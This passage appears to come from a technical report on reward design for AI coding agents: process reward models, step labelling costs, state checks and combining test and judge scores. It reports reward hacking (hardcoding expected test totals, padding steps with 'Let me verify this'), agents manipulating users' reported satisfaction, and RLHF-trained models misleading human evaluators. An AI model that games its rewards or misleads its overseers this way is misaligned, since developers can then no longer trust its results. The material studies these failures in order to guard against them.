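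As Yang and colleagues argue, a constant bias in the judge couldn't make the reference score fall while the training score rises, but a judge's bias can depend on how the policy writes. If Claude Sonnet 4.6 is too harsh on repetitive headings, some of dropout's benefit comes from avoiding them. The researchers acknowledge that their comparison can't rule this out.

The choice of judges can determine which method scores higher. In the Red Queen experiment on mathematical proofs, a panel of three graders gave the best evolved agent an average of 4.33 out of 7 and a human-designed agent 4.07. One grader came from the same search as the evolved agent. Without that grader, the evolved agent averaged 4.03 and the human-designed agent 4.08.

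## What human labels on an agent's steps cost and where they fail

An experienced developer who watched an agent build the expense application could often point to the moment when it went wrong. Suppose the agent decided at step 12 of 100 to store every amount without its currency, but handled the other 99 steps well. A process label on step 12 would record that mistake, and a process reward model trained on many such labels might recognize similar mistakes in attempts that nobody has read.

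### How people label steps

Researchers worked out the basic labelling procedure on maths solutions, which a model writes line by line. In the DeepMind study *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) asked people to find the first major mistake in each solution. A step was a major mistake if it stated something false or if the model would have to undo it to reach the correct answer. Every step before the first major mistake counted as correct, and every step from then on, including the mistake, counted as incorrect.

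In the OpenAI study *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had labellers mark a step positive if it was correct and made progress, neutral if it was correct and reasonable but made no progress, and negative otherwise. For most of the project, labellers stopped at the first negative step.

An agent's work is hard to divide into steps. Between two messages an agent may reason for a page, run three commands and edit two files, and a labeller has to know whether that is one step or six. In *Annotrace*, Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues (2026) point out that text-labelling tools have no built-in unit for a step or a tool call, so it is unclear what to label. Definitions of a step vary even for plain reasoning text. Liu and colleagues' survey of reward models lists one method that scores single tokens and others that merge neighbouring steps.

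Labellers also need a way to find the bad step in a long record. The guidelines in *CodeTracer* (2026) give them a reference solution and a working copy of the software. For a failed attempt, they work backwards from the failing test to the step that produced the error, then through the decisions that led to that step until they reach the earliest one. For a successful attempt, they mark redundant steps, such as reading the same file twice. The expense form may have no failing test to start from, so a labeller would need something like a report of where a volunteer got stuck.

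Labellers can also correct steps as they go. In *ToolComp* (2025), a labeller marks each of the model's tool-use steps as correct or incorrect and rewrites the incorrect ones, and the model continues from the corrected version. This produces examples of good steps as well as labels, but correcting steps consistently is hard. Uesato and colleagues also asked for corrections at first, and some labellers stayed close to the reference solution even when the model had taken a different, valid approach. Lightman and colleagues let labellers write their own steps in an early phase, and the resulting solutions often got stuck in long runs of reasonable steps that made little progress.

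### From step labels to a reward

A process reward model is usually a fine-tuned language model. For step $t$ it gives a probability $p_t$ that the step is good. Lightman and colleagues multiply these probabilities to get one score for the whole solution:

$$S = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t$$

This product is the model's estimate of the chance that all $T$ steps are correct. It suits short solutions better than long ones. If every step gets 0.99, a 10-step solution scores 0.90 and a 100-step attempt scores 0.37, so for a software agent the product would largely measure length. Taking the lowest step score avoids this, but then an attempt with one bad step scores the same as one with twenty bad steps.

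A training procedure can use the step scores more directly. Uesato and colleagues had the policy propose 96 versions of the next step, kept the one with the highest score and continued from there. They then trained the policy to imitate the finished solutions. In the process version of GRPO, a step's advantage is its own normalized score plus those of all later steps. Three steps with normalized scores of 1, −1 and 0.5 therefore get advantages of 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5, and the update makes only the second step less likely.

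Simply adding up raw scores would give an agent a reason to take more steps. If every acceptable step earned 0.1, reading twenty irrelevant files would earn 2 points. One remedy is to reward progress. The designer defines a number $\Phi$, called the potential, that measures how far the work has come, and rewards each step by the change in it:

$$r_t = \Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1}$$

Over an attempt, these rewards add up to the final potential minus the initial one, so a detour that makes no net progress adds nothing to the total. *SWE-MILE* applies this idea to software agents, using potentials that depend on tests.

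### The experiments with mathematics

Uesato and colleagues compared the two kinds of feedback on grade-school maths problems with a 70-billion-parameter language model. They counted wrong final answers and had people check how often right answers came from faulty reasoning. In every case, the model produced 96 solutions per problem and chose one.

| How the model learned | How it chose a solution | Wrong final answers | Faulty reasoning among right answers |
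|---|---|---|---|
| Training on its own solutions with right final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitation, then a reward model trained on final answers | Reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then a reward model trained on human step labels | Reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Training only on final answers produced nearly as many right answers as imitating human solutions, but the reasoning was worse. One solution contained the statement "there are 2 days in a day" but still reached the correct answer, that a man used 12 face masks in two days.

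The last two rows are less favourable to human step labels. A reward model trained only on whether final answers were right did as well as one trained on people's judgments of each step. Its predictions agreed more often with the human step labels (85%) than with the final-answer labels it was trained on (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer. They also had only 9,856 human labels, on 1,560 solutions.

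Lightman and colleagues built a far larger dataset, PRM800K, with about 800,000 usable step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from the harder MATH benchmark. To join the main phase, labellers had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions. The team mostly showed them solutions that the current process reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, because the model had to be wrong about at least one step in each. In a smaller experiment that used a model instead of human labellers, choosing solutions this way made each label about 2.6 times as useful.

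The large process reward model, based on GPT-4, chose among many solutions to each problem and was right on 78.2% of 500 MATH problems. The outcome reward model did only slightly better than a majority vote. On recent science and maths exams, which the models could not have seen in training, the process model scored 72.9%, the outcome model 63.8% and the majority vote 61.3%.

The comparison was not controlled, because the outcome model had learned from about ten times as many solutions and the process model from harder ones. In the smaller experiment, which used the same solutions for both kinds of label, step labels still gave better results at every dataset size. Step labels therefore seem to be better for choosing among maths solutions.

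The result from Lightman and colleagues doesn't settle the question for training, because they deliberately left the model that wrote the solutions unchanged. A judge that selects well can still fail as a reward, as one did for Shum and colleagues. In their survey, Liu and colleagues report a similar pattern for process reward models, which often beat outcome models at selection and search but have a less clear advantage in reinforcement learning. Outcome rewards sometimes do better there, and process models can lead to severe reward hacking, which Liu and colleagues link to noisy scores and possibly to a shortage of step labels.

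Mathematics also suited the method in ways that software doesn't. A wrong line in a maths solution usually leads to a wrong answer, so judgments of the steps and of the result tend to agree. Uesato and colleagues expected less agreement in other domains, because a bad action can improve a result that people rate. For example, manipulating users may increase the satisfaction they report. Maths solutions are also short. Those in PRM800K have about 11 labels each, and a labeller can check most lines from the lines above them. According to Hu and Chong, attempts at the long software tasks in one recent benchmark take between 53 and 532 turns and contain millions of tokens on average. Reading one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, would take about 50 hours at 250 words a minute.

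### What labelling an agent's attempts would cost

Labelling one attempt at the expense application would cost $100 if the attempt had 100 steps, each step took a labeller one minute and labelling cost $60 an hour. A run of 300 updates with 256 attempts each, the size of Lyu and colleagues' maths runs, contains 76,800 attempts. Labelling them all would cost about $7.7 million, and labelling 1% of them would cost about $77,000.

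Measured figures can replace some of these assumptions. *Failure as a Process* (2026) studies 1,794 attempts by coding agents in a terminal, with about 35 steps each. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collects failed attempts at travel planning, web and software tasks, which average 156 steps.

Two other works report how long people took to review a whole attempt. In *Counsel* (2026), people took about 30 minutes for a data-science coding task and 20 minutes for a customer-service conversation. In *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), which covers industrial workflows, they took 8 to 12 minutes. In both works, a language model had already marked possible errors.

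| Basis, at an assumed $60 an hour | One attempt | All 76,800 attempts | 1% of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps at one minute each (assumed) | $100 | $7.7 million | $77,000 |
| 35 steps at one minute each (*Failure as a Process*) | $35 | $2.7 million | $27,000 |
| 156 steps at one minute each (Zhang and colleagues) | $156 | $12.0 million | $120,000 |
| 30 minutes of review (*Counsel*, coding) | $30 | $2.3 million | $23,000 |
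| 8 to 12 minutes of review (*Beyond Final Answers*) | $8 to $12 | $0.6 to $0.9 million | $6,000 to $9,000 |

Labelling every step would probably take longer than the measured review times, because the reviewers mainly checked errors that a model had flagged. Having two people label each attempt would double every figure. The hourly rate also depends on who can do the work, and someone who can tell whether the code will accommodate a second currency may well cost more than $60 an hour.

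A process reward model removes the need to label every attempt, so the more relevant cost is that of labelling its training set. At $100 per attempt, a set of 1,560 attempts, as in Uesato and colleagues' study, would cost $156,000. A set of 75,000, as in PRM800K, would cost $7.5 million, nearly as much as labelling the whole run. Large developers could afford that, but not the $10 billion it would take to label all 100 million attempts in a run like Reflection's at the same rate. An LLM judge, by comparison, can grade a patch for about a third of a cent.

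### Steps whose value shows only later

Storing amounts without a currency looks sensible at step 12 because the charity pays everyone in pounds, and it becomes a mistake only when somebody asks for euros.

Zhang and colleagues measured how early such mistakes occur. In 1,140 failed attempts, annotators looked for the first step that introduced a decisive error the agent never repaired. Half of the attempts continued for at least 48 steps after that step, and 28.4% continued for more than 100. In one attempt at planning a trip, the agent recorded a nightly hotel price as the price for two nights. When it later checked the budget, it corrected a different sum but left the hotel price wrong. Only 170 of the attempts came from software benchmarks, so the exact figures may not apply to coding.

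These annotators could read the whole attempt and knew that it had failed. A person who labels each step as it happens has neither advantage. Stopping at the first mistake saves a lot of work in mathematics, but it is risky with agents, which often repair their mistakes. An annotator who marks step 12 as wrong and stops reading would miss a correction at step 30.

The same problem affects steps that look wasteful. An agent that spends ten steps reading the code for user accounts may learn nothing or may discover that volunteers and treasurers need different permissions.

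Labellers can also mistake an unfamiliar route for a bad one. One agent may write tests for the totals before it builds the form, while another draws the form first and adds the calculations later. Both can produce good applications. Lightman and colleagues withheld reference solutions from their labellers to avoid favouring one path. The labellers in *CodeTracer* receive a reference solution, which probably helps them find real faults but could make them suspicious of anything different. A new product has no reference solution, so labellers fall back on their own habits.

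### How far labellers agree

If two competent people label the same step differently, a process reward model cannot learn a clear answer from them. In the maths study by Uesato and colleagues, people agreed 92% of the time (kappa 0.915) on the step where a solution with a wrong answer first went wrong. But only 21 of 91 candidates had passed the qualification test, and the researchers later discarded the work of four of those 21.

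Agreement was much weaker on solutions with the right answer. When two people judged whether all the reasoning was sound, they agreed on 87% of these solutions, but the kappa was only 0.34 because most of the solutions were sound and two people would have agreed on about 80% by chance. This is a bad sign for software, because step labels should add most on attempts that pass every test.

Annotators agreed even less on long attempts by agents. Zhang and colleagues collected 310 pairs of independent labels. Both annotators picked the same decisive step in 40.3% of pairs and steps no more than five apart in 50.3%. In 38.1%, their choices were more than 20 steps apart. The annotators were 22 computer science students. More experienced developers might agree more often but would cost more.

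*Failure as a Process* reports much higher agreement, with kappas between 0.78 and 0.94 for its main labels. The team considered fully manual labelling of more than 63,000 steps too expensive, so Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels and two people then reviewed each failed attempt independently. Some of the agreement may come from both reviewers starting with the same draft labels. Comparing these figures with those of Zhang and colleagues doesn't show how large that effect is, because the tasks and labels also differed.

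How people define the label matters too. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains a process reward model for agents that search for information. When a stronger model checked the step labels, agreement was high for final answers (a kappa of 0.82), moderate for searches (0.52) and close to chance for intermediate reasoning (0.12). The reasoning labels were based on whether a passage contributed new and useful information. A label for whether a software agent's step makes a form easier to use would be at least as vague.

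### Labels that age and scorers that a policy can exploit

A process reward model is trained on the steps of one policy and then has to score the steps of later versions of that policy. After a few hundred updates, the policy may write longer plans, use different commands or make new kinds of mistakes. Liu and colleagues find that many reward models become less accurate when the subject, the difficulty or even the layout of the reasoning changes. Lightman and colleagues did not have this problem because the model that wrote their solutions never changed.

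A developer can collect new labels during training, but a budget of $77,000 split over ten rounds would pay for labels on about 77 attempts per round, spread over every kind of task in the run. Relabelling may sometimes be unnecessary. In preliminary experiments, Uesato and colleagues retrained their reward model between rounds of training and found no significant benefit. But they trained for at most five rounds on short maths problems, so their policy had little time to move away from the labelled data.

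The policy can also learn to exploit a fixed scorer's errors. A process reward model is a learned judge of steps, and it can make the same kinds of errors as a judge of finished work. If labellers tended to approve of steps in which the agent checked its work, the model may learn to reward the sentence "Let me verify this" whether or not any checking follows. The policy can then write that sentence before each of its 100 steps. It has many more chances to trigger an error than it would with one score at the end, and each reward directly reinforces the words that triggered it.

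### When wrong work persuades people

Human judgment can also become less reliable as the policy gets better at pleasing people. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's answer was correct. Training on human feedback made the model more convincing but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1 percentage points for questions about long passages and 18.3 points for programming problems. Some of the wrong programs passed every test the evaluators wrote.

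The models in that study are old, and the participants judged finished answers under time pressure. A labeller who looks at each command and its output has more evidence and may be harder to mislead. But at one minute per step, the labeller is also under time pressure, and the agent's explanation is often the quickest thing to read. If the agent writes that it has kept the form simple for volunteers, a tired labeller may accept that without checking.

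Choosing which attempts to label can make this worse. Lightman and colleagues showed labellers the most convincing wrong solutions, as scored by their reward model, because those were the most informative. The final answers were known, so labellers could be sure each of these solutions contained a mistake and keep looking for it, but a labeller reading the most convincing attempts at an easy expense form can't be sure there is a mistake to find.

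### Automatic step labels

Researchers have looked for ways to label steps without people. *Athena* (2025) describes the standard method, which came from an earlier system called Math-Shepherd. A model starts from a given step and finishes the solution several times. The share of these continuations that reach the correct answer becomes the step's score:

$$\hat v_t = \frac{\text{continuations from step } t \text{ that reach a correct result}}{\text{all continuations from step } t}$$

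If six of eight continuations succeed after step 11 and only one of eight after step 12, step 12 was probably a mistake.

The scores are noisy. With eight continuations and a true success rate of 50%, chance typically moves the score by about 0.18 in either direction. The scores also depend on the model that writes the continuations, because a strong model may recover from a bad step and a weak model may fail after a good step. *Athena* therefore keeps only the labels on which a weak and a strong model agree.

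The results can still be fairly accurate where the outcome is easy to check. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) uses the method to train a model that writes tests for finding bugs. People inspected 450 of its step labels and corrected 46, or 10.2%. They were reviewing existing labels, so they may have left some errors uncorrected.

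The method takes a lot of computing when attempts are long. Labeling one 100-step attempt with eight continuations from each step requires 800 partial attempts. If a full attempt takes 12 minutes, the median in Reflection's run, and the average continuation is half as long, the labels need about 80 hours of computing in sandboxes. Each sandbox also has to start with the files and data exactly as they were at that step. Liu and colleagues describe using binary search to find the first error, testing the middle step first and then the middle of whichever half contains the error. This needs about seven starting points instead of 100, but it works only if the success rate stays low after the error.

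The larger problem is that every continuation needs a check of whether it succeeded, and open-ended goals lack one. More computing power would not solve this. Tests could label the steps that affect the expense totals. But to label the steps that affect ease of use, an LLM judge would have to rate the form at the end of all 800 continuations, and its errors would end up in the labels.

An incomplete check produces misleading labels even when it works as designed. Suppose the agent hardcodes the test suite's expected totals at step 50. All eight continuations then pass the tests, so step 50 gets a perfect score, but a person who read that step would mark it as bad. Liu and colleagues similarly separate labels for a step's *value*, its expected contribution to the final result, from labels for its *correctness*.

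A language model can also label the steps directly. *FreePRM* (2025) lists this as the other main automatic approach and warns that automatic labels in general can be noisy and need a lot of computing power. In *PRO-Step*, a 32-billion-parameter model's labels matched the research team's on 84% of the steps in 50 attempts. Direct labelling needs no continuations or final check, but it trains the process reward model to copy an LLM judge.

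### Process rewards for software agents

In recent work on coding agents, a "process reward model" often involves no human step labels. *When Agents Go Astray* (2025), by Gandhi and colleagues, uses the term for a language model that compares a coding agent's recent steps with a list of common inefficiencies, such as looping, and sends the agent advice as it works. With a strong commercial model as the adviser, the share of SWE-bench Verified problems that the agent solved rose from 40.0% to 50.6%. The agent's weights didn't change, so this result shows the value of feedback on steps during an attempt but is little evidence about how well step scores work as a reward.

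Han, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-TRACE*, did use their model in reinforcement learning. During training, however, it scores each finished attempt against a rubric written for the task. The researchers trained it on pairs of attempts in which one was better, either because it had passed the tests or because another language model preferred it. The policy's reward combines the score $s$ with the test result:

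$$R = \begin{cases} \gamma + (1-\gamma)\,s & \text{if the tests pass} \\ (1-\gamma)\,s & \text{if they fail} \end{cases} \qquad \tfrac{1}{2} < \gamma < 1$$

If $\gamma$ is 0.7, for example, a failing attempt gets at most 0.3 and a passing one gets at least 0.7. Passing attempts therefore always rank higher, as they did under Shum and colleagues' combined reward.

| Result on SWE-bench Verified | 4B model | 30B model |
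|---|---|---|
| Trained with tests alone | 36.2% | 61.1% |
| Trained with tests and process score | 38.9% | 63.5% |
| The same, with the scorer choosing each action | 40.7% | 71.2% |

Using the score as a reward raised the larger model's success rate by 2.4 points, or 12 problems out of 500, and cut the text it used per problem by about 10%. Using the same scorer to choose among possible next actions during an attempt added 7.7 points. With several complete attempts run in parallel, the success rate reached 69.9%, and the model executed about three times as many commands. This fits the survey's finding that process models are more clearly useful for search than for training.

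*SWE-MILE* does reward progress within an attempt. Its potential has two parts: the number of files relevant to the fix that the agent has seen, and the share of failing tests that now pass. After each change to the repository, the training system runs the tests in the background and updates the second part. An agent that finds the right file and gets two of five failing tests to pass earns some reward even if it never finishes the fix. Both parts depend on information that comes with a finished fix, so the method doesn't extend to a new application with no tests and no earlier solution.

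*Orchard* (2026) comes closer to judging how an agent works. Tests can't distinguish a robust fix from a lucky one, so an LLM judge also reads the whole attempt and scores the agent's checking habits, such as whether it wrote a test that reproduced the problem and whether it took failures seriously. The judge is meant to ignore whether the final tests passed. These habits should also help with the expense application, though an agent can test its code carefully and still build a confusing form.

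### Where human step labels are worth paying for

Unlike a single score, human step labels can locate a fault, such as the missing currency at step 12, without the many attempts GRPO would need to isolate it.

Labellers can also reject a method that works, such as hard-coding the totals the tests expect. Their labels then discourage the shortcut even in attempts that pass every test. Labellers need less expertise to spot this shortcut than to judge design, and they are likely to disagree less often, because they only have to notice that the numbers came from the test file.

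Uesato and colleagues also argue that rating each action can remove an incentive to manipulate people. An agent rewarded for the volunteers' satisfaction at the end of the month could gain by influencing what they report, for example by making complaints harder to submit. If people instead approve or reject each action by itself, and later ratings don't change the reward for earlier actions, the agent gains nothing from influencing those later ratings. The researchers did not test this, because their maths problems gave the agent no opportunity for such influence. The argument also assumes that the person recognizes a manipulative action when it happens.

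The cheapest way to use human labels is to check an LLM judge against them and keep them out of the reward. Suppose a developer pays $100 per attempt to label 200 failed attempts, or $20,000 in total, and gets one clearly bad step from each. If the judge accepts 36% of those steps, with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way, the developer can conclude that it is unfit to supply a reward. The developer can also see which kinds of bad steps the judge accepts. The policy never trains on these labels, so it can't directly exploit the labellers' mistakes, but the developer would still need some new labels as the policy's behaviour changed.

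## Combining tests, judges and evidence from use

A developer who can afford human labels for only a few hundred attempts will want programs to do as much of the checking as possible. Programs cannot check the charity's whole request, but they can check more than the totals. The developer must then decide how to combine the test results with a judge's score, and how much to learn from the people who use the finished software.

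### Turning parts of a goal into checks

An *acceptance test* follows a user through a whole task. For example, a volunteer enters a bus fare of £4.20, the treasurer approves it, and the volunteer's total goes up by £4.20. The treasurer can read a test like this without knowing any code, and might object that the rules also require a receipt. The tests may still be incomplete, but the person who knows the correct behaviour can fix mistakes in them before training starts.

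A check on the *final state* of a database examines what an agent or application recorded, regardless of what it told the user. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a hotel guest who asks a support agent for a quiet room. The booking initially has no special requests, and the support ticket is open. To pass, the booking must end up listing the request, and the ticket must be marked as solved with the right resolution. The check ignores the order of the agent's steps, so the agent may look up either the ticket or the booking first.

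The agent must also tell the guest that the hotel can't guarantee a quiet room. It can word this in many ways, so an LLM judge checks only whether the response says it. This seems a good division of labour, because the judge doesn't have to assess the agent's overall performance.

For the expense application, a state check could test what happens when a volunteer deletes an expense while the treasurer is approving it. Afterwards, the database must contain no approved payment for a deleted expense and no changes to anyone else's records. But each attempt at building the application may organize its database differently, so the checking program would need a common format, such as an export file specified in the request. Requiring that format takes another design decision away from the agent.

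A script can also operate the interface. It can set the browser to phone size and check that the "Save" button is visible, that every field has a label, and that a person could complete the form using only a keyboard. These checks catch real faults, but the script follows steps that somebody has already worked out, so they don't show where a volunteer might get lost.

A training run could test how extensible the code is by having a second agent, which is not being trained, change it. After each attempt, this agent would receive the finished code and a request to add support for euros, and tests would check both the old totals and the new ones. This would add another agent run to every attempt, and it would measure how easily an agent can extend the code, which may differ from how easily a person can. The requested change would also have to vary, or the policy could learn to prepare only for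 euros.

### Training on the final state

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, used state checks as a reward. ThinkingBox, the sandbox they built at Microsoft, lets an agent talk to a simulated customer and change records in a business's systems. Their benchmark has 507 tasks in retail, travel, car insurance and two kinds of internal support. All the checks $c_i$ for a task must pass, so the verdict is their product:

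$$V = \prod_{i=1}^{m} c_i, \qquad c_i \in \{0,1\}$$

In 30 of the tasks, one or more of these factors come from an LLM judge. In the other 477, only the records count.

The researchers trained three Qwen models with GRPO on tasks that were not in the benchmark, then ran each benchmark task 20 times:

| Model | Success before training | Success after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, all weights trained | 51.7% | 60.8% |
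| Qwen3.6-27B, small set of added weights trained | 32.9% | 53.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, small set of added weights trained | 5.7% | 13.3% |

The trained Qwen3.8-27B scored 60.8%, slightly above GPT-6 Astra (58.3%) and below Claude Opus 5 (66.5%). It improved in all five kinds of business, by between 3.9 points in retail and 14.5 points in support for a bank's employees. Li and colleagues trained it on only 187 tasks, which they chose using trial attempts to avoid tasks the model would nearly always fail or nearly always complete. One model played the customer in training and another played it in the benchmark, so the gain can't come just from learning the habits of one simulated customer. The 60.8% is the score of the best saved version of the model, so it is a little too high if the researchers picked that version by its benchmark score.

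Checking the records matters because a judge that read only the closing message could have mistaken many failed runs for successes. Of 79,853 failed runs by 12 models, 81% ended with a normal closing message after the agent had used at least one tool that changes records. In 43% of the failed runs, the checks found a change that should not have been made, such as a duplicate record.

These are good results for goals with a definite end state, which every task had because Li and colleagues excluded those with several defensible outcomes. Reflection's screening similarly removed tasks whose tests a solver couldn't infer from the request. An agent can also pass most of the tasks while telling the customer something false, because the checks examine only the records. The experiment therefore shows that training with state checks can make an agent complete checkable work more often, but not how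 it affects anything the checks don't cover.

### Comparing work with a reference answer

Some goals have no single correct result, but somebody can supply a good example. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, turn such examples into checks with a method called RLVRR (reinforcement learning with verifiable reference-based rewards). Before training, a language model reads a reference answer, lists its key points, and picks short keywords for each one. It also writes small programs that check style, such as length and formatting. During training, ordinary code instead of a judge looks for the keywords and runs the style checks, and the reward is the average of the content and style scores.

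The content score depends on the order of the keywords as well as their presence. For key point $m$, let $K_z^m$ be the sequence of keywords in the reference and $K_y^m$ the sequence in the policy's answer. With $M$ key points, the score is

$$r_c = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{\mathrm{len}\left(\mathrm{LCS}(K_z^m, K_y^m)\right)}{\max\left(\mathrm{len}(K_z^m),\ \mathrm{len}(K_y^m)\right)}$$

where LCS is the longest common subsequence, meaning the longest run of keywords that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. Suppose a reference help page for the expense application mentions "receipt", "photo", "treasurer" and "approve" in that order. A page with exactly those four scores 4/4. A page that adds four more mentions of "receipt" at the end scores 4/8, so padding costs it half the score.

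The denominator mattered, because when Jiang and colleagues rewarded only the share of keywords present, the policy wrote very long answers to collect more of them. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way averaged 17.8 on five benchmarks of open-ended requests, compared with 31.1 for the full method and 9.6 for the untrained model. Training with a learned reward model gave 28.8, and training with a rubric judge gave 28.3. Direct imitation of the references gave 26.7, or 30.5 with ten times as many examples.

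Preparing RLVRR's checks cost only $21.36 in model calls for a run with 10,000 examples, and using them slowed training by less than 1% compared with random rewards.

The evidence is weaker than it looks from these numbers, though. Language models grade several of the five benchmarks, and another language model wrote the references, so some of the gain may come from imitating a style that such graders score highly. The open-ended tasks were also all text tasks. For the expense form, a reference would have to be a good form. Keyword matching could confirm that a new form has the same fields and labels, but it would penalize a simpler form that works better unless a reference resembled it. Jiang and colleagues reduce this problem a little by using three references per request and counting the best match for each key point.

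### Tests that agents write themselves

An agent could also write the missing tests. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) analysed 5,000 attempts by six models at SWE-bench Verified problems to see how much these tests help the agent that writes them. Claude Opus 4.5 created test files in 83.6% of its attempts and solved 74.4% of the problems, while GPT-5.2 created them in only 2.4% and still solved 71.8%.

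The researchers then changed the instructions. Two models received encouragement to write new test files, and two received instructions not to.

| Model | New instruction | Problems solved out of 500 | Change in input text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 359 → 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 371 → 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Don't write tests | 317 → 304 | −49.0% |
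| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Don't write tests | 300 → 291 | −32.9% |

None of the differences in solved problems is statistically significant, but the uncertainty range for Kimi runs from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2, so a real loss is quite possible. Each condition had one attempt per problem, and some of the software around the models changed between the original and new runs.

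The contents of the test files may explain why they made so little difference. All five models that wrote enough of them to analyse used more print statements than assertions, which fail if a value differs from the expected one. On solved problems, Claude's files averaged 20 print statements and 5 assertions per problem. The agents seem to have used the files mostly to see what the program was doing, which can be useful even though it checks little.

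A new application has no existing tests, so an agent's own tests might well help more there than in mature repositories. They would still be a poor source of reward. An agent that thinks the total should include rejected expenses will write the same mistake into its code and its test, and the test will pass. The agent could also raise its reward by writing easier tests. A separate agent that writes tests before seeing the solution avoids the problem of easier tests, though it may misread the request in its own way.

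### Adding or multiplying the scores

Suppose the developer ends up with a test result $T$, which is 1 if the application passes every test and 0 otherwise, and a judge's score $J$ between 0 and 1 for ease of use. There are two obvious ways to combine them:

$$R_{\text{sum}} = 0.5\,T + 0.5\,J \qquad\qquad R_{\text{product}} = T \times J$$

GRPO learns from how the attempts in one group differ. The two formulas affect those differences in very different ways, although both appear to take the tests and the judge into account.

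If eight attempts all fail the tests and have judge scores of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, the sum gives them rewards from 0.1 to 0.4, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest-scored attempt gets an advantage of (0.4 − 0.25) / 0.1 = 1.5, and the lowest-scored gets −1.5. The judge's scores alone would produce the same advantages. With the product, all eight rewards and advantages are zero, so the policy learns nothing from them.

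When only the judge's score varies within a group, lowering its weight from 0.5 to 0.05 doesn't change the advantages, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. A training procedure that only subtracts the mean would keep the judge's influence small at the lower weight.

Now suppose that the attempts with judge scores of 0.3 and 0.7 pass the tests:

| Judge's score | Passes tests? | Advantage with the sum | Advantage with the product |
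|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | No | −1.09 | −0.49 |
| 0.3 | Yes | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| 0.4 | No | −0.69 | −0.49 |
| 0.5 | No | −0.50 | −0.49 |
| 0.5 | No | −0.50 | −0.49 |
| 0.6 | No | −0.30 | −0.49 |
| 0.7 | Yes | 1.88 | 2.26 |
| 0.8 | No | 0.10 | −0.49 |

With the sum, the last attempt gets a small positive advantage even though its totals are wrong, because the judge gave its form a high score. With the product, every failed attempt gets the same negative advantage, including one with a very good form and a single rounding error.

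The choice between the sum and the product matters most early in training. If the policy passes the tests 5% of the time, about 66% of groups of eight attempts contain no pass. In those groups, the sum trains on the judge alone, which gives the policy many chances to find the judge's errors with no test results to correct them. The product gives every attempt in those groups the same score, so the groups are wasted. Li and colleagues faced the same problem in their largest run and replaced groups with identical scores, but the discarded attempts still used computing time.

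If exactly one attempt passes, the product gives it an advantage of 2.47 whether the judge scored it 0.1 or 0.9, so the judge has no influence on that group. Late in training, all eight attempts often pass, and then only the judge's scores distinguish them under either formula. Multiplying by the test result therefore prevents attempts with wrong totals from earning reward, but a policy that reliably gets the totals right can still exploit the judge on ease of use.

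Adding the judge's score to the test result is easier to justify when few attempts pass the tests and the judge is good at recognizing partial progress. Shum and colleagues and Han and colleagues both used rewards of this type, and their test results improved by a few points over using tests alone. Their judges predicted or refined a judgment of whether the code worked. Multiplying the two scores seems safer when the judge rates friendliness, because the tests can't reveal its mistakes, even if multiplying wastes some attempts.

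Replacing $T$ with the share of tests passed wastes fewer groups but gives weaker protection. If that share is multiplied by the judge score, an application that passes 90% of its tests and gets 0.9 from the judge would receive a reward of 0.81. One that passes every test and gets 0.7 from the judge would receive only 0.7, so the first application would score higher despite its wrong totals. It is better to give no reward unless the essential tests pass, and to give partial credit only for the other tests.

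### Merges, reverts and surviving code

Tests and judges both predict whether software will serve its intended users. Once people start to use it, a developer can observe outcomes such as whether maintainers merge a change, whether somebody later reverts it, and whether users keep the result.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, trained a judge on evidence from the use of OpenHands, an open coding agent. They divided about 38,000 conversations between people and the agent into about 152,000 segments, each running from a user's request to the agent's report that it had finished. Only 6% of the segments belonged to a pull request with a known outcome.

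A merge is a crude label because several conversations can contribute to one pull request, and the user may have rewritten the agent's code before merging it. The researchers therefore also measured *code survival*, the share of lines from a segment's commits that remain in the final merged change. If the agent wrote 200 lines for the expense form and 150 of them remain at the merge, survival is 0.75. They could calculate this for only 4% of segments, but it worked better than merges as a training label.

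To learn from the remaining segments, Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 mark each one for up to 24 features. Some concern the agent's behaviour, such as skipping tests or misunderstanding the request, and others the user's next message, such as a correction, a complaint or a request to undo the work. Their judge learned to predict these features for every segment, and the outcome where it was known.

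Judges trained only on benchmark attempts did no better than guessing on the real outcomes, with AUCs between 0.45 and 0.48, so judges that learn from test results may not predict success in real use. Hu and Chong's SWE-Critix shows a milder version of this problem, even though tests define success on all its tasks. Its reported accuracy was 82% on one source of tasks and 62% on another, where always answering YES would have reached 68%. The judges may have failed on real outcomes partly because benchmark attempts contain one request and real conversations contain many. The outcomes are also noisy, which limits how well any judge can predict them.

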